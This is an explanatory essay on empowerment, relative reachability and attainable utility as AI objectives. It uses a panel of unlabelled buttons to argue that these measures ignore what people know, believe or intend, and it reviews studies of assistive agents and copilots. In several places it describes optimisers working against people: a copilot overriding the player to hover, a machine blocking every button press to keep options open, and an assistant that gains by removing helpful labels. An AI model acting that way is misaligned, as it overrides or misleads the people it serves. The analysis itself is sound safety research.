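# Why empowerment and reachability measures ignore what people know and believe

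## Counting options, and a panel of unlabelled buttons

Empowerment, relative reachability and attainable utility formally measure how many options an agent has. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Researchers have proposed these measures as goals for artificial intelligence, or as limits on what it may do, because a designer can compute them without writing down what people value. In their usual form, the measures count what actions could physically bring about, whether or not the person has heard of an option, understands it, or could pick it on purpose.

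Picture a person in front of a panel of eight buttons. Each button sets off one outcome, and no two buttons share an outcome: one brings tea, one opens the window, one calls a nurse, and so on. The panel accepts a single press and then locks. In one room every button carries a correct label. A second room holds the same panel with the same wiring, but there the buttons are blank. All eight outcomes are physically possible in both rooms. In the labelled room, a person who wants the nurse reads the labels and calls her. In the other room she can press the very same button, and if she presses at random she will hit it one time in eight. She still has no way of calling the nurse on purpose. (The single press matters, since with more tries she could learn the wiring by experiment.)

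### The panel as a model

The measures use a simplified model of the world, and the panel can illustrate each of its parts. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, such as "panel untouched" or "panel locked, nurse on the way". It includes only what the designer chose to model, so it leaves out the wallpaper and the person's beliefs unless the designer added them. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as pressing one button. *Transition probabilities* give, for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state. If the panel works properly, these are all 1 or 0. If the button that calls the nurse has a worn contact, pressing it might bring a nurse with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1.

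A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as "press the third button." If that button calls the nurse, a policy that reaches the nurse exists in both rooms, whether or not anyone there has a reason to adopt it.

A *belief* here is the set of probabilities a person gives to whatever she is unsure about. If she trusts the labels, she is almost certain that the third button calls the nurse. If the buttons are blank and she has no reason to favour any of them, she gives it one chance in eight. The two rooms have identical transition probabilities, and only her beliefs differ. Many models in this field cannot represent this difference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds its model from states, actions, transition probabilities, a formula for rewards and a factor that makes later rewards count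 for less. The model does not include beliefs, and its agent has little need for them because it receives the full state at every step.

Researchers often express the number of options in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of eight equally available outcomes takes three such questions, so eight outcomes are 3 bits.

*Mutual information* is how much, in bits, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an engineer who knows the wiring waits in the corridor. The person inside is equally likely to press any of the eight buttons, so he needs 3 bits of information to know which one was pressed. When a nurse hurries past, he knows it was the third, so the outcome has given him 3 bits about the press. The mutual information is the same for the room with blank buttons, provided the person there also presses each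 button equally often, because it depends only on the wiring and how often she presses each button, not on what she intends.

### Why have a machine count options

The idea began outside machine safety, in the 2005 paper *Empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single measure of advantage that would work for any organism. Designers of adaptive systems had been writing a new scoring formula for every case. Sugar is good for a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee, and money for a person. They argued that each of these opens up more possibilities. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where players improved once they understood the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions can have the same result. If two buttons on the panel both brought tea, the second would add no new possibility.

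Counting options appeals to people who build AI because it leaves the designer less to specify. Designers usually direct a learning machine with a reward function, a formula that scores what it does, and such formulas are easy to get wrong. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Even if the designers correct the formula at once, the equipment is still broken. A list of forbidden damage would have to cover every object the robot might meet. A flat ban on irreversible change fails because some tasks require such change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go round a vase when crossing a room but has to break eggs to make an omelette.

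Learning people's values from their behaviour has its own difficulties. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) mentions that people pursue their stated goals badly, sometimes do not know their goals, and change them. The paper offers the analogy of a good parent, who equips a child to make her own decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome for her.

A wrong guess about someone's goal can also harm them. *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment" (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), illustrates this with a drawing of a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. The robot infers that she wants door B and opens that one. A robot that counted the places she could get to would open only B and C, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same spot as C.

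They tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares. In one version, four blocks trap a simulated person at the centre. She cannot move them, but an assistant can, though it does not know where she wants to go. When the assistant tried to infer her destination from a list of two that included the right one, she arrived in all 100 trials. She arrived in 55% of trials when the right one was missing from the list, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a candidate. In the failures, the assistant had pushed a block onto her destination. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence that it had guessed wrong. An assistant that instead maximised the number of distinct positions open to her and the blocks succeeded every time, but her trips were longer (4.8 steps on average, against 2.6 with the assistant that had the short, correct list).

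This supports the motive, though Du and colleagues add that guessing the goal works better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. But it doesn't bear on the blank buttons, because the simulated person knows where her destination is and which way to walk, and heads straight there. In such a world, clearing a path for her is the same as giving her an option she can use.

The other part of the appeal is that people stay able to change course. Turner and colleagues argue that if a machine keeps a wide range of objectives achievable, the one its designers should have given it will often be among them, even if nobody yet knows what it is. A repair robot might finish sooner by cutting the wires behind five of the buttons, but a penalty for lost options gives it a reason to leave them alone, whatever the person at the panel turns out to want tomorrow. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization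 of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design a machine that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, on the grounds that those goals shift and observers cannot reliably identify them. It works instead with a broad set of goals that people might have. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), proposes as a working hypothesis that such a machine could still be both safe and useful. The evidence there consists of proofs and toy cases, so the hypothesis remains open. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the general idea to ordinary software in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, where they trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

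The three measures differ in whose options they count and in what form. Empowerment measures how much information, in bits, an agent's actions could carry to what that agent later observes. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach states of the world than it would have been under a baseline, such as the machine doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation, the method built on attainable utility, measures how much an action changes the machine's own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Empowerment is usually a quantity to increase, while the other two are usually penalties that the machine weighs against its task.

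Counting options still requires value judgements. Someone has to decide which states to tell apart (whether weak and strong tea are different outcomes, for example) and whose options to count. A plain count also gives the tea as much weight as the nurse. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports cases in which helping one user reduced a bystander's control. A machine designed only to keep options open would also have a reason to stop the person from pressing any button, because a press locks the panel. A designer could fix all of these serious problems and the two rooms would still get the same score.

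### Possible, known, and open to choice

"What options does she have?" runs together three questions that the panel can pull apart.

One question is how many outcomes are possible. The answer is eight in either room, and a machine with a good model of the wiring could work that out even if nobody were there. An outcome is a *physical option* if some sequence of the person's possible actions would bring it about, whether or not she knows it. For example, getting the contents of a locked safe is a physical option for anyone who can reach its keypad, because some sequence of presses opens it.

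Another is what she knows to be possible. If a card in the room with the blank buttons lists all eight outcomes but not which button produces each one, she knows that the panel can summon a nurse. Without the card, she might never think of that possibility, which is different from wondering about it and being unsure. Some control may never be discovered by the person who has it. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any effect of this, directly or indirectly, you will never find out that you can do it.

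The card does not help her choose deliberately. She knows a nurse is available and she can press every button, but she has no more reason to press the third than the seventh. An outcome is a *deliberate option* for her if she could bring it about by a plan she has grounds to choose for the sake of that outcome, so a lucky guess does not count. Philosophers of ability disagree about how much she must know to have such grounds, but on most views she clearly has them when the buttons are labelled and clearly lacks them when they are blank.

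The distinction changes what a machine has reason to do. Suppose an assistant has time for one job before the person comes in. It can label the eight buttons or wire up a ninth, also blank, that produces a new outcome. A count of physical options favours the ninth button, because labels add no outcomes. Most people asked to help her would label the buttons instead. A count of deliberate options supports that choice, because the labels take her from none of the eight outcomes to all of them, while another blank button adds nothing.

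In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham object that relative reachability and attainable utility are defined from the machine's perspective and do not measure what humans are capable of, and that empowerment leaves out bounded rationality, the limits on how well people reason and act. The measure in their 2025 paper is meant to count the goals a person can freely choose to reach given her information and cognitive abilities. They want a robot to gain from things such as "properly labelling its buttons".

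A designer could restrict the measures to deliberate options, but the machine would then need a model of what the person believes and how she acts on it. Counting options was attractive because it avoided guesswork about people, and such a model would bring some of that guesswork back. It would also make the count harder to compute. A machine whose score depends on her beliefs could raise that score by changing them, and honest labels are only one way to do that. The crude count also protects the nurse's button before anybody has discovered what it does. If only deliberate options counted, a machine could cut the wires behind all eight blank buttons without lowering its score.

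## Empowerment: how it is defined and whose senses it uses

Empowerment is the oldest of the three measures, and its inventors considered the agent's point of view. In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues wrote that it does not matter how much control an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view". They meant to count only influence that the agent itself can perceive. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the measure as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". Anyone who argues that empowerment ignores what people know therefore has to explain what "visible" leaves out.

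### The most information that actions could carry

The definition comes from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel, a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it, and the channel's *capacity* is the most information that can get through. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal, the world as the channel, and the agent's own later sensor reading as the message that arrives:

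E = max I(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ ; S)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are *n* actions in a row, S is the agent's sensor reading after the last one, and I is mutual information in bits. The maximum is the highest value of I across all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible action sequences.

Mutual information is I = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, before anyone knows what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. In the panel example, suppose the wiring is known and the person can see or hear every outcome. She has one press, so *n* is 1. If she presses each button equally often, the mutual information is 3 − 0 = 3 bits, the same amount that the engineer in the corridor gained. If she presses the tea button half the time and spreads the other presses evenly, it falls to about 2.4 bits. If she only ever presses for tea, it is 0. Her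 empowerment is the maximum, 3 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, show that when each action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent could bring about. When results depend partly on chance, a standard algorithm searches for the best action probabilities. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe the general result as the logarithm of the "effective" number of next states the agent can bring about.

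### Random actions and an empty shell

Before measuring anything, Klyubin and colleagues connect the actions in the formula to a random source independent of everything else in the model, so that any correlation between action and outcome must come from the action's effect. Without this step, a person might press the tea button whenever she hears the trolley in the corridor, when the tea was coming anyway. Her presses and the tea would be correlated even though the presses did nothing.

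The same step also leaves out what the agent would actually do. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell", the body that is left. They want to know what the agent could do in principle. The probabilities that give the maximum are only a means of finding this out, and don't imply that the person at the panel presses buttons at random.

It makes sense to leave a person's usual behaviour out of the calculation, because someone who has tea every afternoon could still call a nurse, and a measure of her options should include that. But this leaves out her ignorance along with her habits and preferences. She may never press the third button because she prefers tea, or because she doesn't know that it calls a nurse. Her empowerment is the same in both cases, though only her ignorance limits what she can do on purpose.

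### Blind plans and the horizon

The basic measure is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react to anything it senses along the way. A *closed-loop* version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. The two versions are equivalent on the panel because it involves only one press.

With longer action sequences, feedback can make a large difference, although Salge and colleagues expected it to change little in most settings and to require much more computation. In the gridworld of *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), an agent that started at the centre and followed a long plan without feedback was very likely to trigger a reset, so the open-loop score was highest in a corridor in the corner. When the agent could see where it was going, the centre scored higher. Gregor and colleagues concluded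 that nobody should use open-loop plans even to measure empowerment.

Later definitions often allow for feedback, though the open-loop form is still used. The feedback versions replace mutual information with *directed information*, which adds up what the actions so far contribute to each new observation. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces this version to Capdepuy (2011) and a more general one to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025).

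The number *n* is the *horizon*, and effects that take longer than *n* steps don't count. If the tea and the nurse both take five minutes to arrive and the reading comes after one minute, she can't tell those two buttons apart. Seven distinguishable readings remain, and the score drops from 3 bits to about 2.8. In an experiment from the 2008 paper, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and the sensor reads the pole's angle after ten pushes. If the pole starts out leaning too far, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment is zero.

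If the horizon is so long that an agent can get anywhere from anywhere, the agent has the same score in every state, so the score no longer helps it choose where to be. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

### Perceiving the result

An early experiment shows that empowerment depends on what the agent's sensor reports. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a simulated agent on an endless grid, where at each step it could move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor reported the positions of both the agent and the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, which corresponds to about 220 distinguishable outcomes. When the sensor reported only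 the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could push the box just as far.

Empowerment can therefore be lower than the number of physical options would suggest. If one button rang a bell in a distant kitchen and another switched on a light there, the person at the panel could not tell the two effects apart, so they would count as one outcome.

Empowerment does take the agent's point of view into account, but only through what she perceives after she acts, not what she knows beforehand. She sees the nurse come in whether or not there are labels, so her empowerment is 3 bits in both rooms.

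### Knowing something beforehand

Klyubin and colleagues had a tool for this too. In the 2008 paper they define *contextual empowerment*, which takes account of information available before the actions begin. A context, C, is any set of facts that the actions do not themselves affect. For each value *c* that the context can take, one computes the maximum separately, and then averages the results according to how often each value occurs:

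E(C) = Σ p(c) · E(c)

Context-dependent empowerment has two special cases. In the "objective" variant, the context is the full state of the world. In the "subjective" variant, it is all or part of the agent's own sensor readings so far. An advantage of the subjective variant is that the agent could in principle calculate it for itself. If the agent's sensors capture the full state, the two variants are the same.

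The context-free version does the averaging first. It blends all possible situations into one set of probabilities, as the primer *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) sets out, and only then looks for the maximum. This order matters a great deal for the panel. Suppose that the eight buttons could be wired to the eight outcomes in any of the 40,320 possible ways, all equally likely. The score then depends on what the context reveals about the wiring:

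| Known before the press | Chance that the third button brings the nurse | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The complete wiring | 1 or 0 | 3 bits |
| Which four buttons lead to which group of four outcomes | 1/4 or 0 | 1 bit |
| Nothing about the wiring | 1/8 | 0 bits |

In the bottom row, every button gives every outcome the same one-in-eight chance, so the outcome carries no information about which button she pressed, however often she presses each one. In the middle row, she can choose only which group the outcome comes from, for example drinks and snacks rather than help and fresh air. That is one yes-or-no choice, or 1 bit.

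The values rise with the amount of information, and this holds in general. Klyubin and colleagues show that knowing a context never gives a lower value than ignoring it:

E(C) ≥ E

The agent can always act as if it knew nothing, so extra information cannot reduce the maximum. Salge and colleagues give a longer version, in which a partial context falls between no context and the full state.

The inequality holds on average, but a particular piece of news can still lower the score. Suppose she knows the wiring, but half the time the power is off and no button does anything. If she doesn't know whether the power is on, she has 1.5 bits. Learning that it is off lowers this to 0, and learning that it is on raises it to 3, so the average is still 1.5.

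In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues also tested whether an agent can build a useful context from its own history. A Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk, tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, and used an infrared sensor to measure the distance to whatever was ahead. They sometimes stood a book in front of it, but the sensor gave only distances and had no separate signal for the book. They then searched for a two-state memory, updated by the robot's latest action and reading, that would maximize contextual empowerment. Depending on how coarsely they rounded the data, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without any context, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits if the calculation included whether the book was there. Where including the book made a clear difference, the best memories usually brought empowerment close to the value with the book known, so the robot had in effect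 acquired an internal sign for the book.

So the subjective variant gives different values for the two rooms. The person has 3 bits in the labelled room, where she knows the wiring from what she has read, and 0 bits in the other room, where she has seen nothing that gives her information about the wiring.

But a designer gets this result only if the model treats the wiring as something that varies from panel to panel. If the model contains the actual wiring as a fixed law, the context-free score is already 3 bits, and by the inequality no context can lower it. Current models often allow for little such ignorance. Jung and colleagues measure information between an agent's actions and the full state that follows. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets the designer select which parts of the state count as sensed, and describes them as the parts the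 agent seeks to control. The designer can match that selection to what a person perceives, but it still concerns the result of her actions, not what she knew when she chose them.

### Influence without success

Now suppose the person has a sheet of labels that are all wrong, and she trusts it. The button marked "nurse" brings tea, the button marked "tea" opens the window, and so on, so each intention leads to exactly one outcome, but never the intended one. If the wiring is treated as known, her empowerment is still 3 bits, because the sheet does not change what the buttons do.

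The mutual information between what she *intends* and what happens is also a poor measure of whether she gets what she wants. Suppose she is equally likely to want any of the eight outcomes. With the wrong sheet, this mutual information is also 3 bits, because anyone who knows how the sheet is wrong can tell from the tea arriving that she wanted the nurse. Yet she never gets what she wants. In the room with blank buttons, where she presses at random, the mutual information is 0 bits, and she gets what she wants one time in eight. Mutual information is therefore higher with the wrong sheet than with no sheet, although she does better with no sheet.

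A faulty button can also leave the score unchanged. Suppose the worn contact on the third button fails one time in ten, so the nurse sometimes does not come. As long as every other button works, "nothing happened" identifies the third button as reliably as the nurse's arrival does, and the score remains exactly 3 bits. Empowerment measures how much her actions influence what she later perceives, not how often they succeed.

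*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the point about wrong labels more generally. It defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows. If an interface swaps the results so that pursuing each goal delivers what pursuing another would have delivered, goal revelation stays the same. But the chance of attaining any swapped goal falls to zero, provided that pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident before the swap. The smallest example has two goals, and the interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that gives no hint of the goal. A swap leaves goal revelation at 0.9 bits but lowers the person's chance of success from 90% to zero.

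They add that Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed a version of this in 2022, when they observed that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface does not change the information that passes from the user's commands to the next state. The paper states that the AI model Claude carried out the derivations and drafted the text, so independent checks of the longer proofs would be useful. The result about swapped labels is easy to verify by hand, because mutual information does not depend on what the variables are called.

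The score is still useful, because a person whose actions make no difference to what happens can get her wish only by luck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express this as a chain of inequalities, using a closed-loop form of empowerment. Empowerment is at least as large as goal revelation, which is at least as large as a quantity that rises with how reliably the person could attain her possible goals. Reliable attainment therefore requires a certain amount of empowerment, but a person can have high empowerment without attaining any of her goals. A person with the wrong sheet and many presses could also work out how the labels had shifted and then use every button, which she could not do if someone had cut the wires.

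### Does the subjective variant already answer the objection?

A defender of the original measure could say that this criticism addresses the wrong version. The subjective variant does not credit a person with options that depend on information they lack. The defender is right about missing information, and later critics should not write as if empowerment had always assumed an all-knowing observer.

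*False belief* is harder to capture. The subjective variant detects when observations are uninformative but not when they mislead the agent, because its probabilities describe how observations actually relate to the state of the world, not what the agent concludes from them. If a factory always packs its panels with sheets that are one place off, anyone who knew about the mistake could work out the wiring from the sheet. The sheet therefore contains full information about the wiring, and the subjective score is 3 bits, even though the person at the panel doesn't know about the mistake and presses the wrong button every time. Sheets packed at random would contain no information, and the subjective score would rightly be 0.

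Letting her compute the score from her own beliefs doesn't help either, because she is certain that each button has its own outcome and so also gets 3 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that a poor world model can skew the value an agent computes for itself. Jung and colleagues' agent learns the transition probabilities as it goes along, so the accuracy of its scores depends on what it has learned.

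*Limited reasoning* causes a similar problem. If a circuit diagram on the wall replaces the labels, an electrician could read off which button calls the nurse, but the person can't, even after looking at every line. Her sensor history contains the wiring, so the subjective score is still 3 bits. Klyubin and colleagues recognised that a full history can become too large to use, so they gave the robot dog a memory with only two states. A designer could represent a forgetful person in the same way. But they chose that memory because it gave the highest score, without trying to match how any actual mind processes what it sees. The maximum over actions also assumes an agent that can exploit whatever the context contains. Abel and colleagues take the maximum over a chosen set of agents, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* sets out. A designer could restrict that set to agents who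 reason as the person does, but would need a model of her reasoning, which the formula does not include.

No variant of empowerment includes *intention*. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, the formula has no variable for a goal. They construct a case in which a person has three moves and one of four possible goals, along with seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. A robot can either keep the switches working and block every route to a goal, or freeze the switches and open the routes. If the switches work, she can flip one or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable courses of events, or 9 bits. If the routes are open, there are only 13 distinguishable courses, or about 3.7 bits, but she can attain whichever goal she has. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block every route to a goal. Better information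 would not change this, because she already observes the full state and the objective and subjective variants agree.

The case is artificial, so they also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In 57.8% of them, the same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation. Those environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were swapped.

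## Assistants trained to empower people

An agent can calculate its own empowerment from its actions and senses. Empowering someone else is harder, because an assistant needs a model of what that person can do and what she notices.

Under the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves. But a real robot can't reliably interpret a word like "harm", and even lawyers argue over what it covers. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) therefore proposes three quantities to serve some of the laws' purposes. The robot's own empowerment would replace self-protection, and the human's empowerment would replace the duty to keep her safe. *Transfer empowerment*, the influence of the human's actions on the robot's sensors, would replace obedience.

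In this scheme, human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what her own sensors detect. The robot controls only its own movements and chooses those that keep her empowerment high. In one simulation, a laser beam bars her way but can't damage the robot. When she is close to the beam, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands in it, because the robot blocks the beam and she can walk past. Her empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside her, because it is then in her way.

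The robot therefore computes her score using its own model of the world, including a model of her senses. To do this, it has to recognise her, predict what follows from her actions, and know what she can do and how she perceives the world. It doesn't have to know what she already believes. Salge and Polani mention that one could compute the score from an agent's earlier experience, as in the subjective variant described in the previous section, but for simplicity they use the "objective" state of the world throughout.

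Only the robot's ignorance lowers the score. Empowerment falls when a learned model cannot predict what an action will do, and Salge and Polani point out that it falls equally whether the world is noisy or the model has had too little training. At the panel, a robot that did not know the wiring would give a low score to the person with labelled buttons, even though she can call the nurse whenever she likes, while a robot that knew it would give the full 3 bits to the person whose buttons are blank.

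Transfer empowerment comes closer to accounting for what a person knows. Salge and Polani expect that if a robot always reacts to a person's gesture in the same way, she will learn the connection and start using the gesture as a command. But the score goes up as soon as the reaction is consistent, before she has learned anything. For example, if a robot fetched a blanket every time she scratched her ear, the score would go up on the first day.

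### Random actions and a lunar lander

Salge and Polani offered small simulations as a proof of principle. Three years later Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method and tried it on people. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward, and added a term to the reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of her empowerment, and c is the weight given to that estimate.

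In the gridworld with the trapped person, they based E_human on the number of distinct end positions across 1,000 simulated action sequences. That was too slow for a program that has to learn while someone is using it, and counting distinct end points makes little sense where positions vary continuously. So they had the program simulate several random action sequences from the current state and compute the variance of the end points. Using variance gave worse results in the gridworld. When the simulated person started in a corner, she reached her goal in 99% of trials instead of 100%, and successful trips took 8.8 steps on average instead of 5.2.

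Variance can also rise when the number of options falls. Suppose the eight buttons move a tray to positions 1 to 8 along a rail. Pressing buttons at random gives the tray's position a variance of 5.25. If someone rewires the panel so that four buttons send the tray to position 1 and the other four send it to position 8, the variance rises to 12.25, although the tray can now reach only two positions. Du and colleagues called their measure a coarse proxy and left a rigorous study of it to later work.

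Their user study used Lunar Lander, a game most people find very hard, in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags with a main engine and two side thrusters. Twenty participants, aged 21 to 49, practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, without being told how they differed. The copilots could override the player's inputs but could not see the landing site, and had only her last 20 inputs to go on. Both earned reward for successful landings. One also earned a bonus for the spread of the craft's final positions across ten random simulations.

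Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated their control over the craft higher with it, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Du and colleagues believed this was the first successful use of empowerment with real users, and their 2020 demonstration holds up well. The result depended on giving the bonus a small weight, 0.001. When they set the weight too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

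Hovering keeps open many positions that landing gives up. A longer horizon might help, because a pilot whose craft runs out of fuel has no options. Salge and Polani had already identified the horizon as a critical limitation, and thought human empowerment was best suited to preventing immediate obstruction.

The estimate assumes the person acts at random, so nothing the real person has read or learned can change it. Random presses at the panel spread over the same eight outcomes whether or not the panel has labels. Knowledge did affect the Lunar Lander study in another way. The copilot kept learning while each participant played, and its reward for landings depended on how well the participant flew, so it could in principle adapt to someone who misunderstood the thrusters. But it could do this because it was rewarded for a known task, and empowerment was meant to make such a reward unnecessary.

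### Learning from what people do

By 2024 the random simulations looked like a dead end for larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* objected that they scale badly and do not necessarily help people achieve what they want. The paper replaced them with *effective empowerment*, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

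Here aₜ and sₜ are her action and the state at step *t*, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The score does not take a maximum over possible behaviour, so an action she never uses adds nothing to it, however much that action could have changed.

The training method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, estimates this without a ready-made model of the world. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records what happens. A neural network then learns to pick out the state that followed a given moment from a set that also includes states from other moments. It learns to do this both with and without the person's action as input. The difference between the two results shows how much her action helps to predict what comes later, and the assistant receives that difference as its reward. As the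 assistant's behaviour changes, the cycle repeats with new data.

On the easiest version of the gridworld, with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the 2020 method but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, where the assistant carried ingredients and dishes for a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91.3 with the new method, 69.3 with a random assistant and 5.1 with the 2020 method. In a ring-shaped kitchen the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. The new method therefore scaled better than the 2020 method on the benchmarks of the time, though no real people took part in the tests.

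Nor did the simulated people lack information. The person and the assistant share one description of the state and have no separate observations, and the paper leaves partial views to future work. Its main theorem relies on something similar. It links effective empowerment to J, the reward a person would get on average across many possible goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of success. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is long enough. It also assumes that she is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she chooses actions with better actual consequences more often than worse ones, to a degree set by β. Someone who trusts a sheet of wrong labels consistently picks the wrong button for her goal, so the theorem does not cover her.

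### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to programming in 2025. The state is the text of the program so far. The assistant suggests text, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and then she writes more.

The training data comes from finished programs, each cut at a random point. A language model estimates how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it. The assistant learns to produce the longest stretch after the cut whose probability as a whole stays above a threshold of 2^(−η), and then stop. This threshold is about 80% in the simulations (η = 0.32) and about 6% in the user study (η = 4).

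The link to empowerment runs through an inequality. The information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the future program can't exceed the uncertainty about that piece:

I(next text ; future text) ≤ H(next text)

If the language model can predict what she is about to write, writing it gives her little influence, and the assistant may as well write it for her. But the inequality doesn't imply that text that is hard to predict gives her much influence. Such text may reflect a real decision about the design, or it may come from someone who is lost.

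For the simulations, the training set contained 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it. The same model played the human programmer in the main test, where it could write up to 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn and had 50 turns for each of 554 new problems. According to the paper, the method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about people because the same model wrote the training solutions and played the programmer, though the method also beat the baselines on success rate when a different model played the programmer.

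The user study is better evidence. Eighteen people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained to stop at choices | Untrained, 20-token limit |
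|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

Participants said they would rather use the trained assistant in 78% of cases (p = 0.015). They found its suggestions more relevant in 61% of cases, but with so few people, that result could easily be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues attribute the preference to the assistant completing only what it is confident about. People might also like shorter, less frequent suggestions for simpler reasons, and comparing the assistant with only one untrained assistant doesn't separate the two explanations.

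The language model's predictions describe a typical programmer more than the one at the keyboard. A beginner may never have heard of a library function that would solve her problem in one line. If the model predicts that function as the likely next step, the assistant writes it, and she gains something she could not have asked for. If the model rates it as unlikely, the assistant stops and leaves the decision to her, and she has no hint that the function exists. The assistant would treat an expert with the same text the same way, although the expert would know about the function and could choose whether to use it.

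### Unknown, unwanted or guessed

People rarely use an option they have never heard of, so an estimate based on behaviour picks up some of what they know. To see how much, suppose the panel unlocks every morning and an assistant has a long record of which button someone pressed and what happened. The estimate from behaviour rises as the presses spread more evenly over the buttons. The last column gives the number of outcomes the person could bring about on purpose.

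| Who presses the buttons | Estimate from random actions | Estimate from behaviour | Deliberate options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with labels who wants each outcome equally often | 3 bits | 3 bits | 8 |
| Someone with labels who only ever wants tea or fresh air, equally often | 3 bits | 1 bit | 8 |
| Someone without labels who has found the buttons for tea and fresh air and uses them equally often | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 |
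| A new visitor each day, without labels, who guesses | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |

Only the estimate from behaviour ever changes, but the nurse's button adds nothing to it either when the person doesn't want a nurse or when she doesn't know she could call one. The visitors who guess get the highest score because a month of blind guesses is as varied as a month of free choices.

This affects what an assistant would learn to do. Labelling the buttons would raise the behaviour-based score of the person who had found only two of them, provided she then began to use the others. But if all the guessing visitors want tea, labels would lead every one of them to press the tea button, and the score would drop from 3 bits to 0. An assistant that maximised this score would have a reason to remove the labels. The case is extreme, since people seldom guess so evenly, but it shows that even a behaviour-based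 score can fall when people learn something useful.

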